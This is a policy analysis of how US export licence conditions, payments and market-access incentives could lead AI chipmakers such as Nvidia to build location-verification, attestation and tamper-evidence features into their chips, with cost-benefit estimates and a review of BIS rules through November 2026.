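# Policy levers that could change chipmakers' incentives to build governance features

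## Governance features and the companies that would have to build them

A governance feature is a function in an AI chip, its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) or its management software that lets an outsider verify where the chip is, what it is or how someone is using it. Interest in these features comes mostly from export controls. The United States restricts which foreign buyers may have the most powerful AI chips, but once a chip is abroad, US officials have few ways to find out whether it stayed with the approved buyer. A trustworthy signal from the chip would help. Chipmakers are best placed to provide one because they design and sell the chips, but they have little commercial reason to do so. A policy lever is a rule, payment, penalty or purchasing condition that a government uses to try to give them a reason.

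### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) that accelerators are used in AI for training, which is processing huge datasets to produce a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model for its users.

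Nvidia designs its chips and writes their firmware, but owns no chip factory. According to the company's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the finished products. Foundries, companies like TSMC that manufacture other firms' designs, have real power because they could refuse to make a chip. But Nvidia decides what the chip can report about itself, including whether it can sign a message and with which key.

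After that, the chip can reach its user by several routes, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete machines containing the chips from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo or HPE. A third group buys through distributors, and these chips are harder to track. There are only a few big distributors (mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow), but they rarely deal with the final customer. They sell through many resellers around the world, which are mostly small.

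The last company in the chain is the data-centre operator, which might be a large cloud company like Amazon or Microsoft, a neocloud (a smaller cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips), or any firm or university with a server room. The operator controls the building, the power and the network connection. Rules that rely on remote checks therefore need cooperation from both the chipmaker, which must build chips that can respond to a check, and the operator, which must let the check and the response through its network.

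Diversion, which means moving a legally exported chip to an unapproved place or user, tends to happen at resellers. Grunewald describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for this unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. They must make inquiries when a deal shows red flags, and they cannot deliberately avoid finding out. The reseller remains liable under US law wherever it is, but proving a case against it can require company records, and perhaps inspections, in a country that may not want to help.

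### Export licences and the chips that need them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. Congress gave the executive branch this power mainly through the Export Control Reform Act. To get a licence for a particular sale, an exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, how many and to whom. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. BIS also announces in advance how it will review a category of applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it nearly always refuses, while under "case-by-case review" it decides each application individually. In January 2026 BIS moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, two powerful but no longer top-of-the-range chips, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

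Policy levers that work through export licences affect only the sales that require a licence. The export controls classify advanced AI chips under 3A090, and computers and other equipment containing them under 4A090. A chip's classification depends mostly on its total processing performance (roughly, how much arithmetic it can do per second, adjusted for precision) and its performance density (that figure relative to the chip's area). Nvidia's list of affected products includes the A100, the H100, rack-sized Blackwell systems and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Since October 2023, such products have needed a licence for China and for a group of other countries that includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They also need one for a buyer in any country if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. A January 2025 rule would have required licences across most of the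 world, but the government announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

BIS is also small for the job. Avellar and Grunewald attribute much of its trouble enforcing existing rules to its modest budget and outdated technology. They doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. Governance features are appealing in large part because chips that answer automated queries reduce the need for inspectors to travel.

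### Inventory software and attestation

The features differ greatly in how much work they require from the chipmaker, and inventory software requires the least. Software of this kind, such as Nvidia's opt-in Fleet Intelligence product, runs on the operator's servers and reports which chips are there and how they are performing. The weakness of this software is that its reports come from machines the operator controls, and smugglers are unlikely to opt in.

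Attestation deals with part of this problem. It is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and the state of its software, and it works roughly as follows:

1. During production the chipmaker gives each chip a unique secret key and publishes, or keeps, a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot make them.
2. A verifier sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs that number, together with a short digest of the firmware it is running, and sends the result back.
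4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key.

A correct signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip. The random number was fresh, so nobody could have recorded the reply earlier. The digest shows whether anyone has altered the firmware.

Checking for a chip's cryptographic signature would expose a dummy server that carries a copied serial number. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men with ties to Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included filling a facility with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, to fool inspectors.

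Chipmakers have already done most of the work of building governance features. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that AMD, Intel and Nvidia were selling chips with many of the necessary functions, and that Google was using similar ones to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres. But these are commercial security features, and their designers were mostly not planning for an owner with a laboratory and a strong motive to break them.

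### Ping-based location checks

Attestation establishes which chip is answering, but not where it is. The more promising way to locate the chip is to time its signed reply. A trusted server at a known place, or "landmark", sends the random number and measures how long the answer takes. Satellite positioning is less reliable because GPS signals often fail to get through data-centre walls, and a determined person can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Timing replies requires more work from the chipmaker than attestation alone, since it has to write firmware for the exchange and set up a network of landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year, which is small by the industry's standards. Researchers have shown a basic version working on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own.

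The arithmetic is simple. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets its signed reply after 5 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so it spent at most 2.5 milliseconds on each leg, and 2.5 × 200 = 500. The chip is within 500 km of the landmark. In general, for a round trip of *t* milliseconds:

distance ≤ (*t* ÷ 2) × 200 km

A circle of that size around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. The check therefore cannot distinguish Malaysia from Indonesia, but it rules out China by a wide margin.

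Cable detours and waiting at routers delay signals in real networks, so the calculated limit can be well above the true distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, works through an example using real ping data, in which the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal from a chip in Tokyo reaches Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds one way, which gives a limit of 933 km and makes China implausible, though the true distance is only about 400 km. If the buyer has quietly resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 km, a radius that takes in both Shanghai and all of Japan.

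A slow reply does not prove that a chip is in China. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls delay "one-sided evidence". A quick reply places a chip near the landmark, but a slow one could come from a distant chip, a bad connection or an operator who is stalling. A sensible rule therefore puts the burden on the operator, so that a smuggler gains nothing by stalling. A chip that answers within the time limit passes, and one that does not counts as unverified, which is a reason to inspect it in person.

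GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper co-published by a company that sells location technology, calls it physically impossible for a smuggler to make a distant chip look close. IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald are less sure, and point to "dark fibre", private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Both positions seem partly right. Light in a private cable still covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so the 500 km limit holds. But dark fibre can fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, which assume that a signal travels much less far in each millisecond.

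Exceeding this speed limit would take a radio or laser link, where signals travel at up to 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier could use that higher figure, but the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow to about 1,400 km, just reaching Shanghai, and a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail the check. Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS suspects this would happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. The remedy is to add landmarks closer to the chips, but an attacker might take over any of them.

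Other gaps have nothing to do with physics:

- A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer, so the check misses any diversion that happens before installation.
- Some data centres have no outside connection, for security reasons, and big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Silence isn't proof of smuggling.
- Location says little about use. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, makes the point with a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

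### Tamper evidence and workload verification

Another weakness of ping-based checks is that they locate the key rather than the chip. If someone with physical access could get the key out of a chip, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could give the right answers while the chip itself worked in Shenzhen. To address this, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes dropping keys and recognising each GPU by small physical quirks of its hardware. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. The certificates in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* rest on a similar idea and also do without the chipmaker's keys, but they give weaker guarantees. If methods like these mature, chipmakers would lose some of their power to block location checks.

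Tamper evidence, the more established approach, is physical protection that leaves a permanent mark when someone tries to get at the chip's secrets. It is good enough if inspectors can visit occasionally. Otherwise, the chip would have to be tamper-proof, which is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a design that seals the accelerator and a separate security processor in an enclosure. An attempt to break in would trigger something like the chip's self-destruction. These protections require new hardware as well as new code. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of serious work to build its own proposed design, with tamper protection as the main difficulty.

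Workload verification is the most demanding feature. It lets a chip's user prove claims about a computation, such as how much computing went into training a model or which dataset was used, without handing over the code or data. The chip does the work in a sealed-off area whose reports the owner cannot forge. This is the only feature on the list that shows what a chip is being used for, so it is the only one that could distinguish a university from a military contractor. It is also the furthest from being something a regulator could rely on if the owner were determined to defeat it.

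CNAS also discussed an "operating licence", under which a chip stops working unless someone renews its permission. This goes beyond verification to control, but foreign customers may not care much about the distinction. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation.

### Who pays and who gains

Chipmakers built attestation because customers wanted it. A bank that rents someone else's GPUs, for example, would like proof that nobody has interfered with them. Customers don't pay extra for a chip that the US government can locate, so chipmakers have little commercial reason to add that feature. The incentive problem gets worse with each step from attestation towards workload verification, as the engineering gets harder and private demand shrinks.

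The public gain from stopping chip diversion could be large. Epoch AI, a research group, counts allegations of diverted or missing chips that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100) by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power it estimates China imported legally or made at home. Some of these allegations are surely wrong, while other cases never come to light. But none of the benefit of stopping diversion shows up in a chipmaker's accounts, because the chipmaker is paid for diverted chips too. Economists would call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction.

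Engineering costs are probably the smaller worry for chipmakers. CSIS reports that their main concern is that customers abroad may come to see American chips as instruments of American regulation and look for suppliers that don't impose such controls, while the compliance work brings no clear commercial benefit. Liability for resale depends on knowledge, so companies may even have a reason to avoid learning where their chips are.

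Chipmakers may build some governance features without being required to. Nvidia is already building location technology, but it is doing so while Congress considers the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory. IAPS has argued that companies should want these features anyway, because better tools against smuggling would reduce the need for broad export bans. That may well be true, but a chipmaker that spends the money has no guarantee that the government will loosen export restrictions in return.

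The idea of guaranteeing market access to chipmakers that build governance features goes back to a January 2024 CNAS report, which proposed "advance export market commitments". The name comes from contracts in which governments promise vaccine developers a market before the vaccine exists. Under the proposal, the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers better access to foreign markets if they built specified security features. Later work went further into what such hardware could do. For example, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a dedicated processor on each device that would make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour.

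## Estimating what a feature costs a chipmaker and what it earns

A policy lever works if it makes building a governance feature more profitable for the chipmaker than leaving it out. Building pays when:

added sales + avoided penalties + public payments + product value > engineering cost + unit cost + lost sales

All of these are in dollars, over the same period, and relative to what would have happened without the feature.

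- Added sales are the profit on chips that the company can sell only because of the feature, for example because BIS grants a licence that it would otherwise have refused.
- Avoided penalties are the fines and sanctions the company expects to escape: the size of the penalty times the fall in the chance of paying it.
- Public payments are grants, tax credits or reimbursements for building the feature.
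- Product value is whatever customers will pay for the feature, or the business it wins, without any government involvement.
- Engineering cost covers design and testing, plus running costs that don't depend on how many chips the company sells, such as landmark servers.
- Unit cost is the extra expense on every chip, such as a new component.
- Lost sales are the profit on chips that customers stop buying because they distrust the feature.

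Both sales terms count profit and not revenue, since a company that doesn't sell a chip doesn't have to pay for making it.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a chipmaker exports 1 million controlled chips a year at $30,000 each, for $30 billion in revenue. Its margin is 70%, so it earns $21,000 a chip. The feature costs $50 million to engineer plus $20 a chip, or $70 million in all.

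If 1% of sales disappear because some buyers don't want a chip that reports on itself, the company loses 10,000 × $21,000 = $210 million, three times the cost of the feature. If BIS responds to the feature by licensing 5% more sales, the company sells another 50,000 chips and earns $1.05 billion. With both effects, the company gains $770 million after paying for the feature.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

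| Change to the example | Feature cost | Profit on lost sales | Profit on added sales | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70m | $210m | $1,050m | +$770m |
| BIS licenses no extra sales | $70m | $210m | $0 | −$280m |
| Distrust costs 5% of sales, not 1% | $70m | $1,050m | $1,050m | −$70m |
| Lost buyers stay away for five years, extra licences last one | $70m | $1,050m | $1,050m | −$70m |
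| Feature costs ten times as much | $700m | $210m | $1,050m | +$140m |
| Margin is 50% | $70m | $150m | $750m | +$530m |
| Chips sell for $25,000 | $70m | $175m | $875m | +$630m |
| Company exports only 20,000 chips | $50.4m | $4.2m | $21m | −$33.6m |

For a large exporter, the feature's cost equals the profit on a third of one percent of sales, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the feature brings in more sales than it loses. A small exporter spreads the same engineering bill over far fewer chips, so the company in the last row would need about 12% more sales to recover the cost.

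The example also assumes that a chipmaker can't replace a lost sale. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) told investors that it was facing supply constraints. When a chipmaker can't make enough chips to meet demand, losing a buyer costs it very little, because another customer takes the chip. Extra licences would also earn it very little, because they would only move chips from one buyer to another. In a shortage, then, both the industry's fear of lost sales and the government's offer of added sales matter less. The shortage may not last, because Nvidia's commitments to buy supply and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter.

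### What the features cost

Published estimates for ping-based location checks are far below $50 million. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed at most several dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It called these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, fifty servers would cost roughly $0.4 million to $1.1 million over three years.

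A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer reported, matches Avellar and Grunewald's higher figures. It allows for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, and perhaps six months for the firmware update. Most of the gap comes from the number and price of the servers. The working demonstration on H100 chips ran on rented Google servers, so a chipmaker may not need to buy its own. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the necessary hardware is already on the chips, which is why neither estimate includes a unit cost.

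The higher estimate of the feature's cost comes to at most $13.5 million in the first year. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Nvidia reported a company-wide margin of 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that price and margin, a company that sells a million chips would lose $187 million if its sales fell by 1%, about 14 times the cost of the feature, and would earn another $935 million if its sales rose by 5%. It would recover the cost of the feature by selling about 720 more chips.

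These estimates leave out some of a chipmaker's likely concerns, such as the staff needed to follow up on chips that fail the check. Nvidia has also warned investors that features required by governments could introduce vulnerabilities and expose it to liability. Still, even at ten times the higher estimate, the cost would be less than 1% of the profit on those million chips.

For features that need new hardware, the largest cost may come from delay. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination*, drawing on conversations with semiconductor companies, estimates that adding a small controller to the circuit board would take a few months and changing the silicon itself more than two years. A change to the silicon that delayed a new generation of chips could be very expensive. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in that October quarter, or about $8 billion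 a week. Losing even one week of sales would cost about $6 billion in profit, though in practice many customers would wait or buy the older model. A policy that asks for new hardware should therefore give chipmakers enough notice to include it in a generation they haven't finished designing.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate for the House version of the bill, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, the threshold at which a mandate counts as large. That estimate covers only the requirement that companies that don't need a licence give the Commerce Department information when it asks. It leaves out the cost of location checks required through licences, because CBO doesn't treat licence requirements as mandates, on the grounds that nobody is entitled to a licence. CBO also estimates that about ten extra staff at BIS would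 cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment that would have the Commerce Department analyse the potential costs of the security mechanisms.

### What customers want anyway

Commercial demand for attestation comes largely from confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a sealed-off area that even the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation lets a customer check that this protection is in place before uploading sensitive data.

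Because of this demand, Nvidia has already paid for most of what a location check needs. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), Nvidia's version is an optional software update that uses the confidential computing functions of its GPUs. The estimate counts only the additional work as a cost of the governance feature, because Nvidia would have paid for the rest anyway.

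Demand for location checks themselves looks weaker. According to The American Bazaar, an Nvidia official gave a commercial reason for the software, saying that data-centre companies that buy fleets of processors commonly track how they are performing. Large owners have reasons to keep an inventory, and even the trade association that opposes a tracking mandate accepts that there are valid commercial reasons for location verification. But Nvidia gives away its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. At the beginning of December 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is small next to the roughly 3.6 million chips that Nvidia's data-centre revenue for a single quarter would buy at $30,000 each, though the comparison is rough because that revenue also includes networking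 equipment and the tool is fairly new.

Even a small product value would matter. In the original example, customers willing to pay $70 more for a $30,000 chip would cover the whole cost of the feature. Making up for a 1% loss of sales would take $210 more per chip.

### How much revenue depends on foreign trust

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 19% in the year to January 2025 to 9% the following year. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, as $25.0 billion out of $130.5 billion in the first year and $19.7 billion out of $215.9 billion in the second. Revenue from everywhere else grew by 86% between the two years. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, China's share was about 8%, or $7.9 billion.

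Little of this now comes from AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres. Shipments of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H200, were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in that July quarter. By December it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), although it had made $2.4 billion in China the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Its forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter excludes China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026).

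A policy designer would most like to know how much revenue comes from customers elsewhere who might be put off by tracking, such as a cloud company in Malaysia or a ministry in the Gulf. Nvidia's accounts don't show this. During its 2026 fiscal year the company switched from reporting revenue by shipping destination to reporting it by the direct customer's headquarters, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. On the new basis, customers outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $1.3 billion of the $96.2 billion in the July quarter. But revenue from servers that a Gulf ministry buys from Dell would count as American, because Dell is the direct customer, so the true exposure must be larger. BIS may be better placed than investors to estimate it, because licence applications state the quantity and the buyer.

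### The H20 summons

The main evidence that distrust reduces sales comes from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China to comply with US limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to keep exporting the chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. In July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors.

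In August 2025 the US government began granting licences that let some Chinese customers buy the H20 again, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them. The Chinese government restricted the sales, and Nvidia couldn't sell the stock it had. Nvidia told investors that US proposals for mandatory chip features had led China to question the H20 in public, which discouraged customers from buying it. If this is right, a draft bill was enough to reduce sales of a chip that didn't have the feature.

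The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears. The $4.5 billion charge came from the American licence requirement, three months before the summons, so it can't count as a cost of distrust. What happened afterwards was mostly the Chinese government's decision, and it had other reasons to keep Nvidia out, including its wish to build up domestic chipmakers. The US government licensed small quantities of the H200 from February 2026, but China restricted those sales too, and Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion. Those other reasons explain the H200 restrictions at least as well as distrust does. In September 2025 Chinese antitrust regulators had also made a preliminary finding against Nvidia for selling degraded chips to Chinese customers, which had nothing to do with tracking.

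Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips also continued after the allegations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China, so people are still taking legal risks to get them. Owners may worry less about smuggled machines, though, because they can keep them off the internet.

A licence to sell earns a chipmaker nothing if the buyer's government blocks the purchase, and its terms can reduce the profit. Nvidia's H200s must pass through the United States for inspection, which triggers a 25% import tariff that the company has not been able to pass on. If the same tariff applied to the added sales in the worked example, it would reduce the $1.05 billion gain by $375 million.

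### Does tracking harm trust, or open markets?

Because Nvidia has so little business left to lose in China, the trust argument now mostly concerns other countries. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, predicts in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would respond to a tracking mandate by advertising their own products as tracking-free. Countries that should be core customers would then have to choose between better American chips and Chinese ones that they might see as more private. Flynn calls allies' existing concerns about American technology "unfounded", so his argument requires only that buyers distrust the chips, even if the chips are secure.

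Flynn's evidence is mainly about software, such as governments replacing American programs with open-source ones. Switching AI chips is harder because there are fewer alternatives. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing from an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. Even if China tripled its production, as Transformer reported it was trying to do, Huawei would have few chips to spare for export. This shortage limits lost sales for now, but will do so less as Chinese output grows. A customer who switches may also write software for the new chips and be hard to win back, which is why the five-year row in the table matters.

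Supporters of the bill reply that verification would let American companies sell more. Without it, they argue, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let smugglers get chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also points out that the bill doesn't require kill switches or geofencing (blocking a chip from working outside a set area), and that a location ping doesn't give anyone hidden access to the chip. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) adds that a chip can confirm its location without sending any of its user's data.

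The technical part of this reply is convincing for ping-based checks but much less so for workload verification, which concerns what customers do with their chips. Flynn objects to workload verification in particular. The commercial part still depends on BIS approving more exports in return, but CBO expects BIS to deny more licences under the Chip Security Act. That outcome is close to the second row of the table, where the chipmaker loses $280 million. The advance market commitments that CNAS proposed are a way to remove that risk.

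The two sides also disagree about what would happen without the feature. If a Gulf buyer could have bought the chip anyway and refuses it because of the feature, the chipmaker loses a sale. If BIS would have refused that buyer a licence, the chipmaker has no sale to lose, and even a reluctant purchase of a verified chip is a gain. The trust argument is therefore strongest for countries that can buy American chips without a licence, and weakest for those already refused one.

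A direct test outside China has just begun. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia presumably doesn't expect to lose many customers over this, though it made the announcement three days before Huang faced senators. Congress was also preparing to add the Chip Security Act to the NDAA, the annual defence bill. If those neoclouds keep ordering at the same rate as Nvidia's other customers over the next few quarters, the 1% loss in the worked example will start to look too high.

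## Attaching conditions to export licences

BIS could require governance features in many exported chips without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports (shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country. It also lets BIS skip the public consultation that most American regulations need. BIS used these powers to issue its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect the day it was published.

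BIS has used the same powers for three important AI chip rules since the start of 2025. The rules required certificates, customer checks, laboratory tests and audits, but none required chipmakers to build a function into their chips.

### How a condition gets into a licence

A condition can apply only to a sale that needs a licence. Sales to countries on BIS's list need one, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear that sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere do too. In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries and to some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Sales to Japan and most of Europe normally need no licence.

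BIS can write a condition into a single licence, as a promise by the exporter or the buyer, or into the policy it applies to every application. The January 2026 rule takes the second approach, giving exporters case-by-case review if they supply nine certifications and otherwise applying a presumption of denial.

BIS could require a governance feature by adding a tenth certification. For example, the exporter might have to certify that each chip can answer a signed, timed location check, and that the buyer will keep the check switched on and let the replies through its network. The exporter is often a server builder or distributor that can't add the feature itself, so it would have to ask the chipmaker for it. Nvidia would then hear about the requirement from its customers as well as from BIS.

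BIS can also reward buyers and sellers who meet its conditions. A licence exception lets a seller ship without applying for a licence if the sale meets published terms. Validated end-user (VEU) status approves a particular buyer in advance. In 2024 BIS opened VEU status to data centres, so that approved operators could receive controlled chips through a quicker process if they met security conditions. BIS could offer either reward for chips with a governance feature.

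Checking compliance is the hardest step. Before shipment, BIS and the other departments that review licences rely mostly on what the exporter submits. Afterwards, BIS depends on reports, outside auditors and occasional visits, and it can revoke a permission if it finds a breach. In the January 2026 rule, BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely, using "any methods it deems appropriate", which is broad enough to include remote location checks on chips that support them.

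### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule that would have required licences across most of the world was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it in its last days, in January 2025. BIS would have judged applications by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer agreed to. The rule also added licence exceptions and set detailed conditions for data centres that wanted VEU status. An operator with that status would have had to:

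- get an accredited outside assessor to certify its security every year and make the result available to BIS
- install software and hardware that could detect and defeat tampering
- have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips
- agree a shipment security plan with the chip provider, and report any theft or loss within 30 days
- vet staff with unescorted access to the building
- keep windows out of the server area, and have either guards on patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

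If it broke the agreement, BIS could revoke its status worldwide and deny it chips or licences.

Almost all of these conditions applied to the operator. The tampering condition came closest to requiring a governance feature, but an operator can't redesign an Nvidia chip, so it would have had to buy servers with tamper protection or add protection around ordinary ones. If enough operators had asked for protected servers, chipmakers might have had a commercial reason to offer them.

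Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, and the baseline security obligations were to start in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May 2025 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American allies before the announcement. BIS didn't formally rescind the rule for another 18 months, and CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, still showed VEU security conditions in August 2026. An operator that had prepared early would have spent money meeting conditions that BIS had already abandoned.

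### H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule covers the H200 and other chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. It allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau.

Most of the requirements apply to the exporter. It must show that the sale won't make American customers wait longer for chips, and that production for China won't take foundry capacity from chips for American users. The total processing power it sends to China can't exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American users of the same product. It must also list remote users in China and six other countries, and describe how the Chinese buyer will secure the building and screen its customers.

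An independent American laboratory checks a sample from every shipment to make sure that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The laboratory has to confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" described in the application, which go beyond speed, so if an application described a location check, the laboratory would presumably have to test it. BIS therefore already has a way to check a governance feature before export, at least on a sample of chips.

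After export, the conditions are much weaker. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS, who saw serious problems in verifying the certifications because buyers could redirect chips once they were inside China. The cap is also generous. Khawam puts it at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the number of chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Location checks would help with only part of the verification problem, because they could reveal that a chip had moved a long way but not who was using it remotely.

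The payment to the government is the 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing. Khawam notes that critics have questioned whether it is legal.

In the worked example, a 25% tariff on a $30,000 chip comes to $7,500, while the governance feature costs $70 a chip, about a hundredth as much. Nvidia sought the licences despite the tariff, which suggests that chipmakers will accept an expensive condition if it opens a large enough market. But a company pays the tariff only on chips it sells, whereas it pays for engineering up front, and a tracking feature could also put off customers in other countries.

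The H200 policy produced few sales because China restricted the purchases. Khawam suggests that China did so partly because it was reluctant to pay a tariff to its main rival. None of the American conditions involved tracking the chips, so the episode provides little evidence about whether Chinese buyers would accept a location check.

### The November 2026 remote access rule

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia. For years BIS had treated such rentals as outside its rules. It concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export and confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

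BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that position. The interim final rule took effect immediately, on 19 November, while BIS collects comments and considers changes. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each. Morrison Foerster explains that operators have to add up the computing power of data centres that work together as one system, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting customers between sites.

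The rule also requires a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

BIS's summary of the rule lists requirements for licences, reports and "robust due diligence" on customers, including who owns them. These duties fall on exporters, foundries and data-centre operators. The summary contains no requirement for a feature in the chip.

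The rule may still have prompted Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds, which the company announced 11 days after the rule took effect. According to Martin, Nvidia also said that it would implement the new rules worldwide and keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were still there. A company that has to investigate its customers has reason to want better information about them, which partly offsets its incentive not to know where its chips go. But Nvidia was also under heavy pressure from Congress over smuggling, so the rule may not have been the main cause.

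Martin also spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the rule would slow sales to honest customers who had already passed checks, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval. This is direct evidence, though from only one reseller, that sellers would respond to a reward for verification.

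BIS could reward buyers whose chips respond to regular location checks by extending the exemption for American companies to them. It hasn't offered this, but policy designers can propose it during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

### Licensing under the AI OVERWATCH Act

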